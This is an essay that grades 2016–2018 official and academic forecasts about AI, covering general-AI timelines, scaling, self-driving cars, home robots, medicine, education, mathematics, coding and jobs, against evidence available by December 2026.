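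In an interview with *Wired* that autumn, quoted in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, President Obama said that with the right benchmarks later generations would be able to see general AI coming, "over the course of three decades, five decades", if it came at all. The council recommended that a subcommittee watch for milestones and report on them regularly to senior officials. The warning signs were well chosen, and by 2020 they gave reason to doubt the covering letter.

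### What could the panels have known about scaling?

The 2016 panels could have known very little about whether AI would become general. Stanford's panel listed large-scale machine learning first among active research areas, but nobody had yet published a curve linking a system's size to its performance across many kinds of task.

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence had slightly more evidence to go on. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, published in December 2017 by Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu, showed that error fell in a regular way as training data grew, in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. The paper got little attention outside the field. The committee heard mostly doubts about deep learning from its witnesses. One concern was that it needed large datasets that were expensive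 to obtain. Another was that Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, seemed to be breaking down, which threatened the supply of cheap computing power. The Foundation for Responsible Robotics thought the technology could plateau once researchers had picked "all the low hanging fruit". Other witnesses were more hopeful and pointed to chips designed for AI. The committee concluded that the focus on deep learning risked drawing attention away from other branches of AI that might produce the next big advances, and it asked the government and universities to support them.

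By 2018, the slowdown in chips that the committee thought would hold back AI had not been the main limit for some years. Within a month of the committee's report, in May 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, an analysis of the largest training runs since 2012. The compute in these runs had doubled about every three and a half months and had grown more than 300,000-fold in all, while Moore's law alone would have given a sevenfold increase. The rest came mainly from laboratories using more chips at once and running them for longer, so the compute in a model depended on how much money a company would spend as well as on how fast chips improved.

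In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the relationship a formula. When nothing else holds the model back, its prediction error L falls with training compute C roughly as

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a reduction of 11 per cent. A thousand times the compute reduces it by 29 per cent. Some of the trends in the paper held over a more than ten-million-fold range.

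In the GPT-3 results published in May 2020, small, regular gains in predicting words came with a sudden gain in a skill that nobody had trained for. Brown and colleagues had trained models of several sizes. The second largest, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit addition right only about half the time, while the largest, with 175 billion, always got it right. Earlier that year, a sceptic could reasonably have doubted that an improvement of 11 per cent for ten times the computing power would lead to general AI.

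The Lords had less excuse than the 2016 panels for expecting AI to stay narrow, though a parliamentary committee could hardly have found the Baidu paper without help from its witnesses. The American commissioners had no excuse. They were right that the best models of early 2021 lacked common sense, but the published curve for those models showed no sign of flattening.

The Lords' advice to support other branches of AI has held up better than the doubts about deep learning that prompted it. Prowler.io, one of the companies they visited, was combining several approaches, including reinforcement learning, which the reasoning models that appeared from 2024 rely on heavily. However, these models apply reinforcement learning to large language models, so the combination came from within deep learning rather than from a rival to it.

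### When did they think general AI would come?

The White House's 20-year forecast runs to October 2036, so it is too early to judge whether it was right. But calling general AI "very unlikely" in that period deserves criticism now, because the National Science and Technology Council's own sources did not support that wording. In the footnote to its sentence about a consensus, the council reported that expert opinion ranged from 2030 to centuries away. It also cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers gave at least even odds of general AI by 2040, which is hard to reconcile with "very unlikely" by 2036.

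The council discounted early dates because past predictions had been too optimistic. Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, but it took forty years, and early hopes for machine translation were also disappointed. That is a sensible reason to distrust forecasts of AI. But the council also cited a review which found that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips, and this applies equally to its own 20-year forecast. The poor record justified giving a wide range of dates, not the late date the council stated with confidence.

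Several well-informed people now expect general AI well before 2036. Hassabis expects it within two to three years, *The Free Press Journal* reported in "It's Soon" (October 2026). Shane Legg, another DeepMind founder, sees a 65 per cent chance of what Legg calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to a November 2026 report on the news site Digg. Earlier in 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) Patel expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

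Others expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and a chance of about 20 per cent that AI would improve itself past every human expert before 2029. In the House of Lords in February 2026, Lord Ranger told ministers that most experts expected general AI between 2040 and 2045, if at all (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 3rd February 2026*, 2026).

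These people are not all forecasting the same event. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has proposed testing whether one trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, which hardly any human could do. Legg's minimal version requires much less. Erdil's date is for machines doing all the work, which could come years after they become able to do it. In another Lords debate, Lord Tarassenko recommended a Google DeepMind paper that sets out five levels instead of a single threshold (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI Debate*, 2026). The lowest level, "emerging" AI, corresponds to the ability of an unskilled person. On a scale like that, general AI has no single arrival date, and a government would have to say which level it was preparing for.

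The council's definition covers every cognitive task, so one common task that people can do and the best models cannot is enough to show that general AI has not arrived. ARC-AGI-3 was such a task in March 2026. People could solve all its puzzles and the leading models scored under 1 per cent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper of that month. In November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup, Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Models closed most of that gap in eight months, but some of it remains, and there is a larger gap in housework.

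If the White House's "very unlikely" means a 10 per cent chance, its forecast will have a squared error of 0.01 if general AI has not arrived by the end of 2036 and 0.81 if it has. Ten per cent now looks much too low, since even Erdil's median implies a substantial chance of general AI before 2036.

### Who disagreed at the time?

On 6 September, five weeks before the report, the White House (2016) published the 161 responses to its request for comments. The opening pages of the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) include a joke about welcoming our new overlords, a plea from a truck driver, a long theory about the Kabbalah, and a comment from a college student who thought that AI would keep growing until it was at least as complex as a human being.

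The professional societies agreed with the majority. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main American society for AI researchers, wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about "superintelligent AI", and that successes such as AlphaGo had misled people into thinking AI systems had general, transferable intelligence. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery wrote that superhuman AI was decades away and might never come. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, also thought that general AI was unlikely in the near term, and that doomsday scenarios belonged in novels and school debating clubs.

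The best-known dissent came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley that studies how to keep very capable AI safe. MIRI wrote that experts largely agreed that AI would one day surpass people in general reasoning, but disagreed widely about when, and about what the systems would look like. It did not predict an early date, but argued that researchers should start safety work immediately because nobody knew when the breakthroughs would come and there was already useful work to do. It listed work on giving systems the right objectives, making them pursue those objectives reliably, and designing them so that people can correct mistakes. One of its two research programmes was for the case in which advanced AI resembled the machine learning of the day, which is what happened.

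Others who took general AI seriously did not think it was close either. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI placed the problem of building systems that share their users' values in "the very long term". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, proposed four research topics but gave no date in the passage that MIRI reprinted. MIRI reprinted parts of fourteen responses on safety and the long-term future of AI, and none of these extracts mentions language models. The dissenters were right to treat the date as uncertain, but they did not foresee that progress would come through language models.

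The day after the House of Lords AI committee published its report, The Entrepreneurs Network, a London think tank, objected in *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018) that the committee had set superintelligent machines aside. When the Lords debated the report that November, the astronomer Lord Rees said AI was "still at the baby stage" compared with what its proponents expected in the coming decades (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate*, 2018). Attendees at the Asilomar conference had already agreed in January 2017 to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI.

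The White House's answer to the dissenters seemed not to depend on when general AI would arrive. The National Science and Technology Council argued that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have "little impact on current policy", because the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fears were justified. Either way, the council said, it should deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems and fund research on longer-term ones. MIRI, which had itself advised against broad regulation, called the council's report "very promising".

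The argument that the two sets of policies were nearly the same holds only if general AI is decades away, as the council assumed in 2016. If it might come within ten years, a government would also want to know who was training the largest models, how those models were doing on the three warning signs, and whether their developers could reliably shut them down. It would need to check what companies reported, which is unnecessary for a program that spots fraudulent log-ins. The council asked companies to keep officials informed of milestones but proposed no way of checking their reports.

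## Did they foresee which abilities would come first?

A panel could be wrong about general AI and still be right about the order in which particular skills would arrive. The best test of this is the 2016 report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, in which a panel examined city life domain by domain and looked ahead to 2030. The panel wrote that transport would probably be one of the first areas where ordinary people had to trust an AI system with a critical task, and that a self-driving car would be most people's first AI with a physical body.

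By the end of 2025, far more people had used a chatbot than had ridden in a driverless car. Generative AI reached nearly 53 per cent of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI.

The table grades the panel's main checkable claims in six of its eight domains. It leaves out employment, which has its own section below, and poor neighbourhoods. The chapter on poor neighbourhoods mostly describes work already under way in 2016, such as predicting which children are at risk of lead poisoning, and contains little that can be scored as a forecast.

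| Domain | What the panel expected | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | Autonomous transport will soon be commonplace | Partly borne out |
| Transport | Traffic jams and parking problems become obsolete by 2030 | Not yet decidable, but very unlikely |
| Home robots | Robots stay limited to narrow jobs | Borne out |
| Home robots | Robots can handle objects in the home, perhaps around 2025 | Partly borne out |
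| Healthcare | AI takes over some of the mental work of clinicians | Partly borne out |
| Healthcare | No fully automated radiology within fifteen years | Not yet decidable |
| Education | AI aids spread in classrooms and homes | Partly borne out |
| Public safety | Cities rely heavily on AI by 2030 | Not yet decidable |
| Entertainment | People hold increasingly human-like conversations with machines | Borne out |
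| Entertainment | AI tools help amateurs make good music and other content | Borne out |
| All domains | Machines do complex reasoning less well than people | Wrong |

### Self-driving cars

The panel had grounds for optimism about self-driving cars in 2016. In 2004 no team had finished the desert course in a driverless race organised by the US military's research agency. Twelve years later Google's cars had covered more than 1.5 million miles, and Tesla had added a partial self-driving feature to its customers' cars through a software update. The panel cited a forecast that self-driving cars would be in wide use by 2020. It also expected software to outdo people "in the near future" at the seeing and sensing needed for driving.

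From this, AI100 predicted in its overview that traffic jams and parking problems would become obsolete, and that city-dwellers would own fewer cars and live further from work. The panel was more careful in the transport chapter, where it wrote that the effect on total car use was hard to predict, because empty cars would make trips too and people who could work or rest on the way would accept longer journeys. Self-driving cars might therefore add to the traffic, a possibility that the overview leaves out. The overview also lists flying vehicles among the likely sights of 2030, but in the chapter the panel did not expect people to travel in them routinely by then.

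Progress was slow after 2018. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a paid service near Phoenix that December, but with safety drivers still in the cars. Uber sold its self-driving division in December 2020, and Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in October 2022. In mid-2023, nearly seven years after the panel wrote "soon", Californians were taking almost no paid driverless trips, according to Stanford HAI. General Motors gave up on its robotaxi company, Cruise, in December 2024.

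The number of robotaxi trips then rose quickly. By late 2025 Waymo was providing about 284,000 paid trips a week in California, with most of the growth coming after February. Across Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta it had roughly 2,500 driverless cars and 450,000 trips a week, or about 26 trips per car per day. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go service went from 1.5 million rides in 2022 to 4 million in 2024 and about 11 million in 2025, or about 210,000 a week.

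These services are still far from commonplace. The five American cities have nearly 8 million inhabitants, so even if every passenger lived in them, Waymo's figure would come to fewer than six trips a week for every hundred residents. The operators have also mostly chosen places with good weather, whereas the panel wrote about a typical North American city, and many of those have snow for months. The operators also keep remote staff to take over when a car cannot cope.

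"Soon commonplace" was wrong as a yes-or-no forecast, so it counted as false in the Brier calculation above. It is still "partly borne out" on the five-grade scale because driverless taxis operate as an ordinary paid service, though they arrived later and on a much smaller scale than the panel predicted.

The forecast about traffic jams and parking runs to 2030, but it would need an extraordinary change to come true. Even if Waymo's fleet tripled every year through 2029, slightly faster than Apollo Go's rides grew in 2025 (2.75-fold), it would have about 200,000 cars in a country with more than 280 million registered vehicles. Replacing the driver with a computer also does not take a car off the road, so for jams to disappear, passengers would have to share cars or cities would have to charge for road use at busy times. The panel mentioned tolls and discounts but did not forecast that cities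 would adopt them.

### Robots in the home

The panel was much more cautious about home robots. It wrote that early hopes for many new kinds of home robot had come to nothing. People had bought sixteen million Roomba vacuum cleaners, but these work only on flat floors, and real homes have steps and staircases. The panel expected robots to deliver packages, clean offices and help with security, but thought the cost of reliable hardware would keep them in narrow roles for the foreseeable future.

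That was a good forecast. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a 2026 review for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain found that robots already deliver food in several cities, move goods around warehouses and inspect remote infrastructure. The market for robots that clean floors or mow lawns is about 10 billion dollars. Robots still do most handling and assembly tasks only in the laboratory, with warehouse picking the main exception.

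The panel also made a riskier guess. Hundreds of laboratories had recently acquired cheap, safe robot arms, and the panel thought the resulting research on handling objects would be useful in the home "perhaps around 2025".

BEHAVIOR-1K tests whether that has happened. Its designers asked people which household tasks they wanted robots to do and turned the answers into 1,000 activities that require a robot to move around a home and handle things over many steps. The best system in the 2025 competition completed 12.4 per cent of the tasks, and scored about 26 per cent with partial credit for finishing some of the steps. The homes are simulated, and a real kitchen may well be harder, although Stanford HAI's highlights describe these as "real household tasks".

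Robots do far better on short tasks that someone has shown them many times. On RLBench, another simulated test, the best method succeeded 89.4 per cent of the time on 18 tasks such as stacking objects, after 100 demonstrations of each. The best score in 2022 was about 48 per cent.

Some household skills have come further than the BEHAVIOR-1K scores suggest. Rivière and Denain judge that laundry folding and tidying are closest to real use, because robots have done both in unfamiliar homes with unfamiliar objects. Cooking is far behind. Robots have grilled meat and made a sandwich, but none has attempted a complete recipe such as a pasta dish. The Norwegian company 1X has opened a waiting list for a household humanoid priced at about 20,000 dollars and promises deliveries in 2026. The date the panel guessed was about right for laboratory demonstrations but too early for a machine that families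 can rely on.

Humanoids have made more progress in factories. One of Figure AI's robots loaded more than 90,000 parts over eleven months at a BMW plant in South Carolina. In November 2026 Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. Factories can arrange parts to suit a robot, whereas families won't rearrange their kitchens for one. Both trials also involved narrow tasks of the kind the panel had in mind.

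The panel did not foresee how engineers would build these machines. It expected some older forms of AI to return by 2030 as researchers ran into the "inevitable limitations" of systems that learn everything from data. In robotics the opposite has happened so far. Engineers used to write separate modules for seeing, planning and moving, and many now train one network that goes directly from camera images and spoken or written instructions to movement. Rivière and Denain found that every leading company working on the hardest tasks starts from a model with broad prior training. They cite a Toyota Research Institute comparison in which such a model matched or beat single-task systems on nearly every task, across 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation.

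### Hospitals, schools and police

In healthcare, the panel thought that over fifteen years software could take over the doctor's task of comparing a patient's symptoms with known diseases, while the doctor supervised. This would depend on enough data and lighter regulation. The panel complained that American privacy law blocked the flow of patient records and that regulators were slow to approve diagnostic software. It also complained that clinicians had lost confidence in electronic records because they were badly designed.

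The medical AI that spread widely in 2025 helped with paperwork. Doctors in several hospital systems reported spending up to 83 per cent less time writing notes with AI tools, according to The AI Track's *Stanford AI Index 2026 Finds Faster AI Progress, Bigger Costs*. A tool that drafts notes from a consultation needs no shared archive of patient records and makes no diagnosis, so it avoids most of the obstacles on the panel's list. This gives some support to the panel's view that data and rules were holding back medical AI, although nobody has tested this by removing them.

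There is much less evidence that AI has improved diagnosis or patients' health. Only 5 per cent of more than 500 studies of clinical AI used real clinical data, according to Virtual Uncle's *Stanford’s 2026 AI Report Card Is Out and Nobody Looks Great* (2026), a newsletter summary of the AI Index. The panel's forecast about clinicians' mental work has therefore proved only partly right.

The panel made a more specific prediction about medical images. It doubted that radiology would be fully automated within fifteen years, but thought that software would probably speed it up by sorting scans or giving a second opinion. It reasoned that a computer can easily tell a liver from a kidney, but a doctor has to make the finer judgement of whether a slightly darker smudge in the liver might be cancer. The panel's doubt about full automation cannot be confirmed until the fifteen years are over.

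The panel expected AI tutors and other aids to spread considerably in class and at home, without replacing teachers. It deserves credit for taking machine tutors seriously. It described programs that gave hints to pupils stuck on a mathematics problem, language apps that corrected pronunciation, and software that graded essays. It blamed schools' slow uptake on a lack of money and of solid evidence that the technology helped pupils learn.

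Neither problem kept children from using chatbots, since they could do so without their school buying anything. Nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have used an AI chatbot or companion, according to a Common Sense Media survey that the broadcaster OPB covered in *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots, new research shows* (October 2026). Only half of US middle and high schools have a policy on AI, according to AI Index figures reported by Stark Insider (2026). The panel was right that AI would spread among pupils, but it had pictured teachers assigning tutors built for one subject, and much of what pupils came to use was general chatbots they found for themselves.

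The forecast on public safety is the hardest to judge. The panel expected the typical city in 2030 to "rely heavily" on surveillance cameras that detect suspicious events, on drones and on software that predicts crime. Many American police departments were already using CompStat, a crime-mapping system that the panel called a first step towards predictive policing, so a forecaster who assumed no change would also have expected some use of such tools in 2030. The panel's forecast will be right only if cities rely on them heavily, and 2030 is still four years away.

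The same chapter mentions cybersecurity in one sentence, as a field where machine learning was "making an impact". Cybersecurity skills turned out to be among AI's fastest-improving abilities. Cybench is a set of 40 professional-level security challenges, such as breaking into a deliberately weakened website, and the hardest took skilled people almost 25 hours. Stanford HAI reports that AI agents solved 15 per cent of the challenges without guidance in 2024 and 93 per cent by early 2026. Cities, hospitals and schools have to defend their networks against agents with these skills, so cybersecurity deserved far more space than predictive policing.

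### Conversation, music and pictures

The panel made its best forecast, six years before ChatGPT, in the chapter on entertainment. It correctly predicted that people would interact with robots and entertainment systems through dialogue, "perhaps constrained at the start, but progressively more human-like". Earlier in the report, it noted that language research was shifting from systems that respond to set phrases towards ones that can converse. It also imagined healthcare assistants that doctors could talk to freely.

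However, the panel did not foresee how much else a machine that converses well could do. It treated dialogue as a better way to operate a device, and did not suggest that people would ask the same program to draft a contract, explain a blood test and fix a spreadsheet. It also predicted that the machines would acquire "emotion, empathy", which is too vague to score, because whether a program that writes sympathetic sentences has empathy depends on how the word is defined.

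The panel was less successful on the speed of change. It wrote that AI does not deliver a life-changing product "as a bolt from the blue" but improves step by step. This described the technology fairly, since GPT-3 had nearly the same design as GPT-2, but it was a poor guide to public experience, because more than half the population was using generative AI within three years. The panel did allow in its policy chapter that small improvements in technique or computing power could occasionally produce "novel, game-changing applications", which is close to what happened.

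It also foresaw that AI would make music and pictures. It predicted that better tools would help amateurs compose music or choreograph a dance, and that there would be a "proliferation of AI-created media". Its example of composing software was MuseScore, a program in which a person writes out a score, so the prediction may have been more about helping composers than about machines that compose alone. Another example, the website WordsEye, turned a written description into a three-dimensional scene, which is roughly what image generators now do far better.

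By 2026 the streaming service Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. On peak days they were more than half of all uploads, according to Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026). But AI tracks get only 1 to 3 per cent of streams, and in 2025 up to 85 per cent of those streams were fraudulent. Deezer labels the tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations, which must account for some of the gap between uploads and listening.

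The panel correctly forecast that media would become easier to create. It wisely declined to predict what people would enjoy, writing that tastes were already fluid and that a flood of AI-made media would make them harder to foresee.

### Mathematics and software

According to Smith, the 2026 AI100 panel said people had believed the creative industries, mathematics and software development were beyond AI's reach. The 2016 panel partly foresaw AI's progress in the creative industries but not in mathematics or software development.

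The 2016 report discusses mathematics mainly as a school subject. The panel quoted a list of abilities in which no machine could match the versatility of people, including proving theorems, creating art and writing histories. It also observed that AI researchers were paying less attention to theorem proving because its methods were hard to connect to the real world, which was true of the logic-based programs of the time. Nobody on the panel suggested that the neural networks displacing those programs might learn to prove theorems.

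In 2025 Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, which was enough for a gold medal. It worked in ordinary language within the normal time limit. The year before, 28 points had been enough for silver. In May 2026 an OpenAI model produced a research result by disproving Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026).

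On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. That is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. Dan Kagan-Kans reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (November 2026) that a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026), by Douglas, Gross and colleagues, reports that the committee also said OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind the proof.

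The 2016 report treats programming similarly. Its domain chapters describe programming as something AI would help to teach, through toy robots and tutoring software, and to grade, in online courses with tens of thousands of students. The panel did not list writing software among the things AI itself might do by 2030.

On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real faults in existing programs, the best models went from about 60 per cent of the human level in 2024 to nearly 100 per cent in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. OpenAI said in February 2026 that the test had lost its value, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026).

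FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, sets a higher standard. It grades a change to a program by whether the program's maintainers would accept it, so code that works but is badly written can fail. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 per cent, the best result in Anthropic's comparison in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). The best model therefore still falls short about half the time, but the panel had not expected AI to do this work at all.

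In its policy chapter, the panel wrote that people were likely to focus on tasks that machines could not do as well, including "complex reasoning and creative expression". The claim about creative expression is too vague to score, because whether a machine's song is as good as a person's is a matter of taste.

The half about reasoning is wrong. The panel expected machines to manage the simple tasks and leave the hard ones to people, but a model can now settle an eighty-year-old conjecture and still misread a clock. In Stanford HAI's figures, the best model read the time correctly from pictures of analogue clocks only 50.1 per cent of the time, against 90.1 per cent for people. This failure does not support the panel's prediction, because reading a clock is not complex reasoning.

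## Did they predict whose work would change?

The belief that machines would leave complex reasoning and creative work to people also shaped the forecasts about jobs. The most detailed forecast is in the December 2016 White House report, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*. The Executive Office of the President expected AI "in the decade ahead" to raise demand for highly skilled workers and lower it for the less skilled, as computers had. Economists call this skill-biased technical change. The decade ends this month, so the forecast can now be assessed.

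### How the estimates were made

The White House gave a range of 9 to 47 per cent for the share of American jobs under threat over the next decade or two. The higher figure came from *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which Frey and Osborne asked which jobs a machine could take over completely. With a group of machine learning researchers, they read the entries for 70 occupations in O\*NET, a US Labor Department database that describes the tasks in each occupation and rates the skills it needs. They gave an occupation a 1 if the best equipment of the day could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 otherwise.

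They then picked nine O\*NET ratings for abilities and working conditions they thought would be hard to automate for another decade or two. Three concerned work with the hands, such as manual dexterity, two concerned creativity, such as originality, and four concerned social skill, such as persuasion and caring for others. They trained a statistical model on how these ratings related to the 70 labels and used it to give each of 702 occupations a probability of automation. Occupations that scored above 0.7 accounted for 47 per cent of US employment, or about 65 million jobs.

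| Occupation | Researchers' own label | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | None | 0.99 |
| Cashiers | Automatable | 0.97 |
| Waiters and waitresses | Not automatable | 0.94 |
| Heavy truck drivers | None | 0.79 |
| Delivery drivers | Automatable | 0.69 |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | Not automatable | 0.69 |
| Customer service representatives | None | 0.55 |
| Interpreters and translators | None | 0.38 |
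| Graphic designers | None | 0.082 |
| Software developers (applications) | None | 0.042 |
| Writers and authors | None | 0.038 |

Frey and Osborne tested the model by training it on half of the labelled occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this a hundred times with different halves. It scored nearly 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This shows that their judgements followed a consistent pattern, but they could still have been wrong about what machines could do. The model's predictions also differed from some of those judgements, as with waiters.

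The lower figure came from Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, writing for the OECD in 2016. They objected that machines take over tasks rather than whole occupations, so a machine that does half of a bookkeeper's tasks changes the job without abolishing it. Counting by tasks, they put 9 per cent of jobs at risk of complete replacement. However, they started from Frey and Osborne's view of which tasks machines could do. The two estimates therefore differ in how they get from tasks to jobs, and their agreement about which workers were at risk is weak evidence that those workers were.

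### Which workers, according to the White House?

The White House economists sorted Frey and Osborne's occupations by hourly wage. According to the report's text, 83 per cent of jobs paying less than 20 dollars an hour would come under pressure from automation, compared with 31 per cent of jobs paying 20 to 40 dollars and 4 per cent of those paying more.

The chart that goes with this passage has a different measure on its axis, "Median Probability of Automation". If five jobs score 0.2, 0.5, 0.83, 0.9 and 0.95, the median is 0.83, but only three of the five, or 60 per cent, are above the 0.7 line. The axis label is probably right, because Jason Furman, the chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers, had shown the same numbers that July under the title "Probability of Automation". On either reading, low-paid workers were at far greater risk.

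In the speech *Is This Time Different?*, Furman (2016) called the Oxford scores a "highly uncertain guess" and set aside the dispute over whether 47 or 9 per cent of jobs were at risk. He relied on the ranking, saying that even if the exact numbers were off, "the relative magnitudes are massive". The White House was therefore much more confident about whose jobs were at risk than about how many.

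The economists made their own estimate for driving. They listed 3.7 million jobs in six occupations, including 364,000 self-employed ride-hailing drivers, and judged what share of each occupation self-driving vehicles could threaten. The share was 80 to 100 per cent for heavy trucks but only 30 to 40 per cent for school buses, because someone would still have to look after the children. In total, they estimated that 2.2 to 3.1 million jobs could be threatened or substantially altered, more than half of them in heavy trucks. They did not count any new jobs and said the change might take "years or decades", so the estimate is too vague to score.

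The report expected automation to affect drivers before housecleaners, because a car is given a specific destination, while "clean the house" is a much looser instruction. This was right, since robotaxis now carry paying passengers and no robot cleans a whole house. Frey and Osborne's model had given delivery drivers and housecleaners the same score for automation risk.

### Why the method pointed at low-paid work

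The nine ratings favoured well-paid occupations. Low-risk occupations averaged 51 for originality, against 32 for high-risk ones, and the gap for persuasion was almost as wide. Manual dexterity was also supposed to protect a job, but it averaged 22 in the low-risk group and 36 in the high-risk group. In practice, the main protection in the model was originality and social skill, and managers, engineers and lawyers have more of both than cooks and cashiers do.

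Frey and Osborne argued that creativity would be hard to automate mainly because programmers would have to state human values clearly enough to encode them, and conversation because it depends on a mass of common sense that people find difficult to put into words. Both arguments assume that somebody has to write the knowledge down for the machine. Language models instead learn from billions of sentences that people wrote for other purposes, and then from people's ratings of their answers. Robots have no comparable supply of examples of handling objects.

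One passage of the 2013 paper anticipated AI's effect on work better than its scores did. Frey and Osborne wrote that "even the work of software engineers may soon largely be computerisable", since algorithms might learn from big databases of code to write programs. But writing software needs originality, so the model gave application developers a 0.042 probability of computerisation. The White House expected a great need for skilled developers and thought jobs requiring creativity or social interaction would "thrive".

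The White House report also contained a good argument against its own forecast. Skilled workers had become more expensive, which gave companies a reason to invent tools that let cheaper staff do specialist work. The report's examples were software for medical imaging and tax preparation. It concluded that the direction of AI might shift, but did not change its forecast.

### Whose work have language models reached?

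Researchers now measure an occupation's exposure, meaning how much of its work a language model could do or help with. One widely used measure, by Eloundou and colleagues (2024), has GPT-4 rate the tasks in O\*NET, the same database Frey and Osborne used. Another, the Anthropic Economic Index, records how often people bring each kind of task to Anthropic's model Claude, and whether they hand the task over or work on it with the model.

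By such measures, well-paid work is often the most exposed. Digital Applied (2026), a business guide, cites an AI vendor's figure that the most exposed workers earn about 47 per cent more than unexposed ones. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a French Treasury paper, reports that the first redundancies attributable to AI were mainly in finance and IT, two of the most exposed industries. It adds that some firms blame AI for redundancies they make for other reasons.

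The most detailed evidence on employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the American payroll company ADP. The study follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in each month, and sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11 per cent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the other three groups it grew by about 10 per cent. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others, up from a gap of 15 per cent a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and employment fell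 in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them.

It is still unclear whether AI caused the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators and urge caution. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, it shrinks when they account for the education an occupation requires, and it is wider in the ADP data than in national surveys. Their sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. But the gap persists without technology firms and computer occupations, and it has kept growing long after interest rates peaked. According to a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of young people in exposed work in the US and the UK.

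The French Treasury (DG Trésor) is more cautious. It also reports an apparent slowdown in the employment of young workers, but concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms have adopted AI only modestly.

The White House's forecast about who would be affected is wrong whether or not AI caused the employment gap among young workers. If it did, AI has hurt those entering exposed occupations such as software development, while employment of their peers in less exposed jobs grew. If it didn't, AI has had little visible effect on any group, including the low-paid. The scores for some low-paid work look better than the rest. Frey and Osborne gave customer service representatives a middling 0.55, and young workers in that occupation have lost ground while older ones have not.

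### How many jobs have gone?

AI has displaced few workers so far. In the ADP data, total employment rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, and even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI it rose by about 4 per cent. Digital Applied reports that overall unemployment had not jumped by June 2026 either. It cites a March 2026 study by Anthropic, which found only a small and insignificant difference in unemployment between workers exposed to AI and those insulated from it.

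Frey and Osborne wrote that their 47 per cent figure made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", because wages, regulation and public attitudes would affect the pace. The White House put the figure in context by noting that shrinking and closing businesses destroy about 6 per cent of American jobs every three months, while other businesses create slightly more. Spread evenly over twenty years, a loss of 47 per cent would come to about 0.6 per cent a quarter, a tenth of the normal turnover. It is too early to judge the range of 9 to 47 per cent, because the period it covers runs to 2036.

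The White House expected the economy to keep most people in work, and so far it has. The forecast deserves little credit for this, because anyone who assumed no change would have predicted the same. Its firmest warning was less accurate. It said that "at a minimum" occupations such as drivers and cashiers would face displacement or restructuring, causing hardship for millions in the short run without new policies. The short run has passed without this happening to drivers. The ADP data are a poor guide to cashiers because the sample has too few retail firms.

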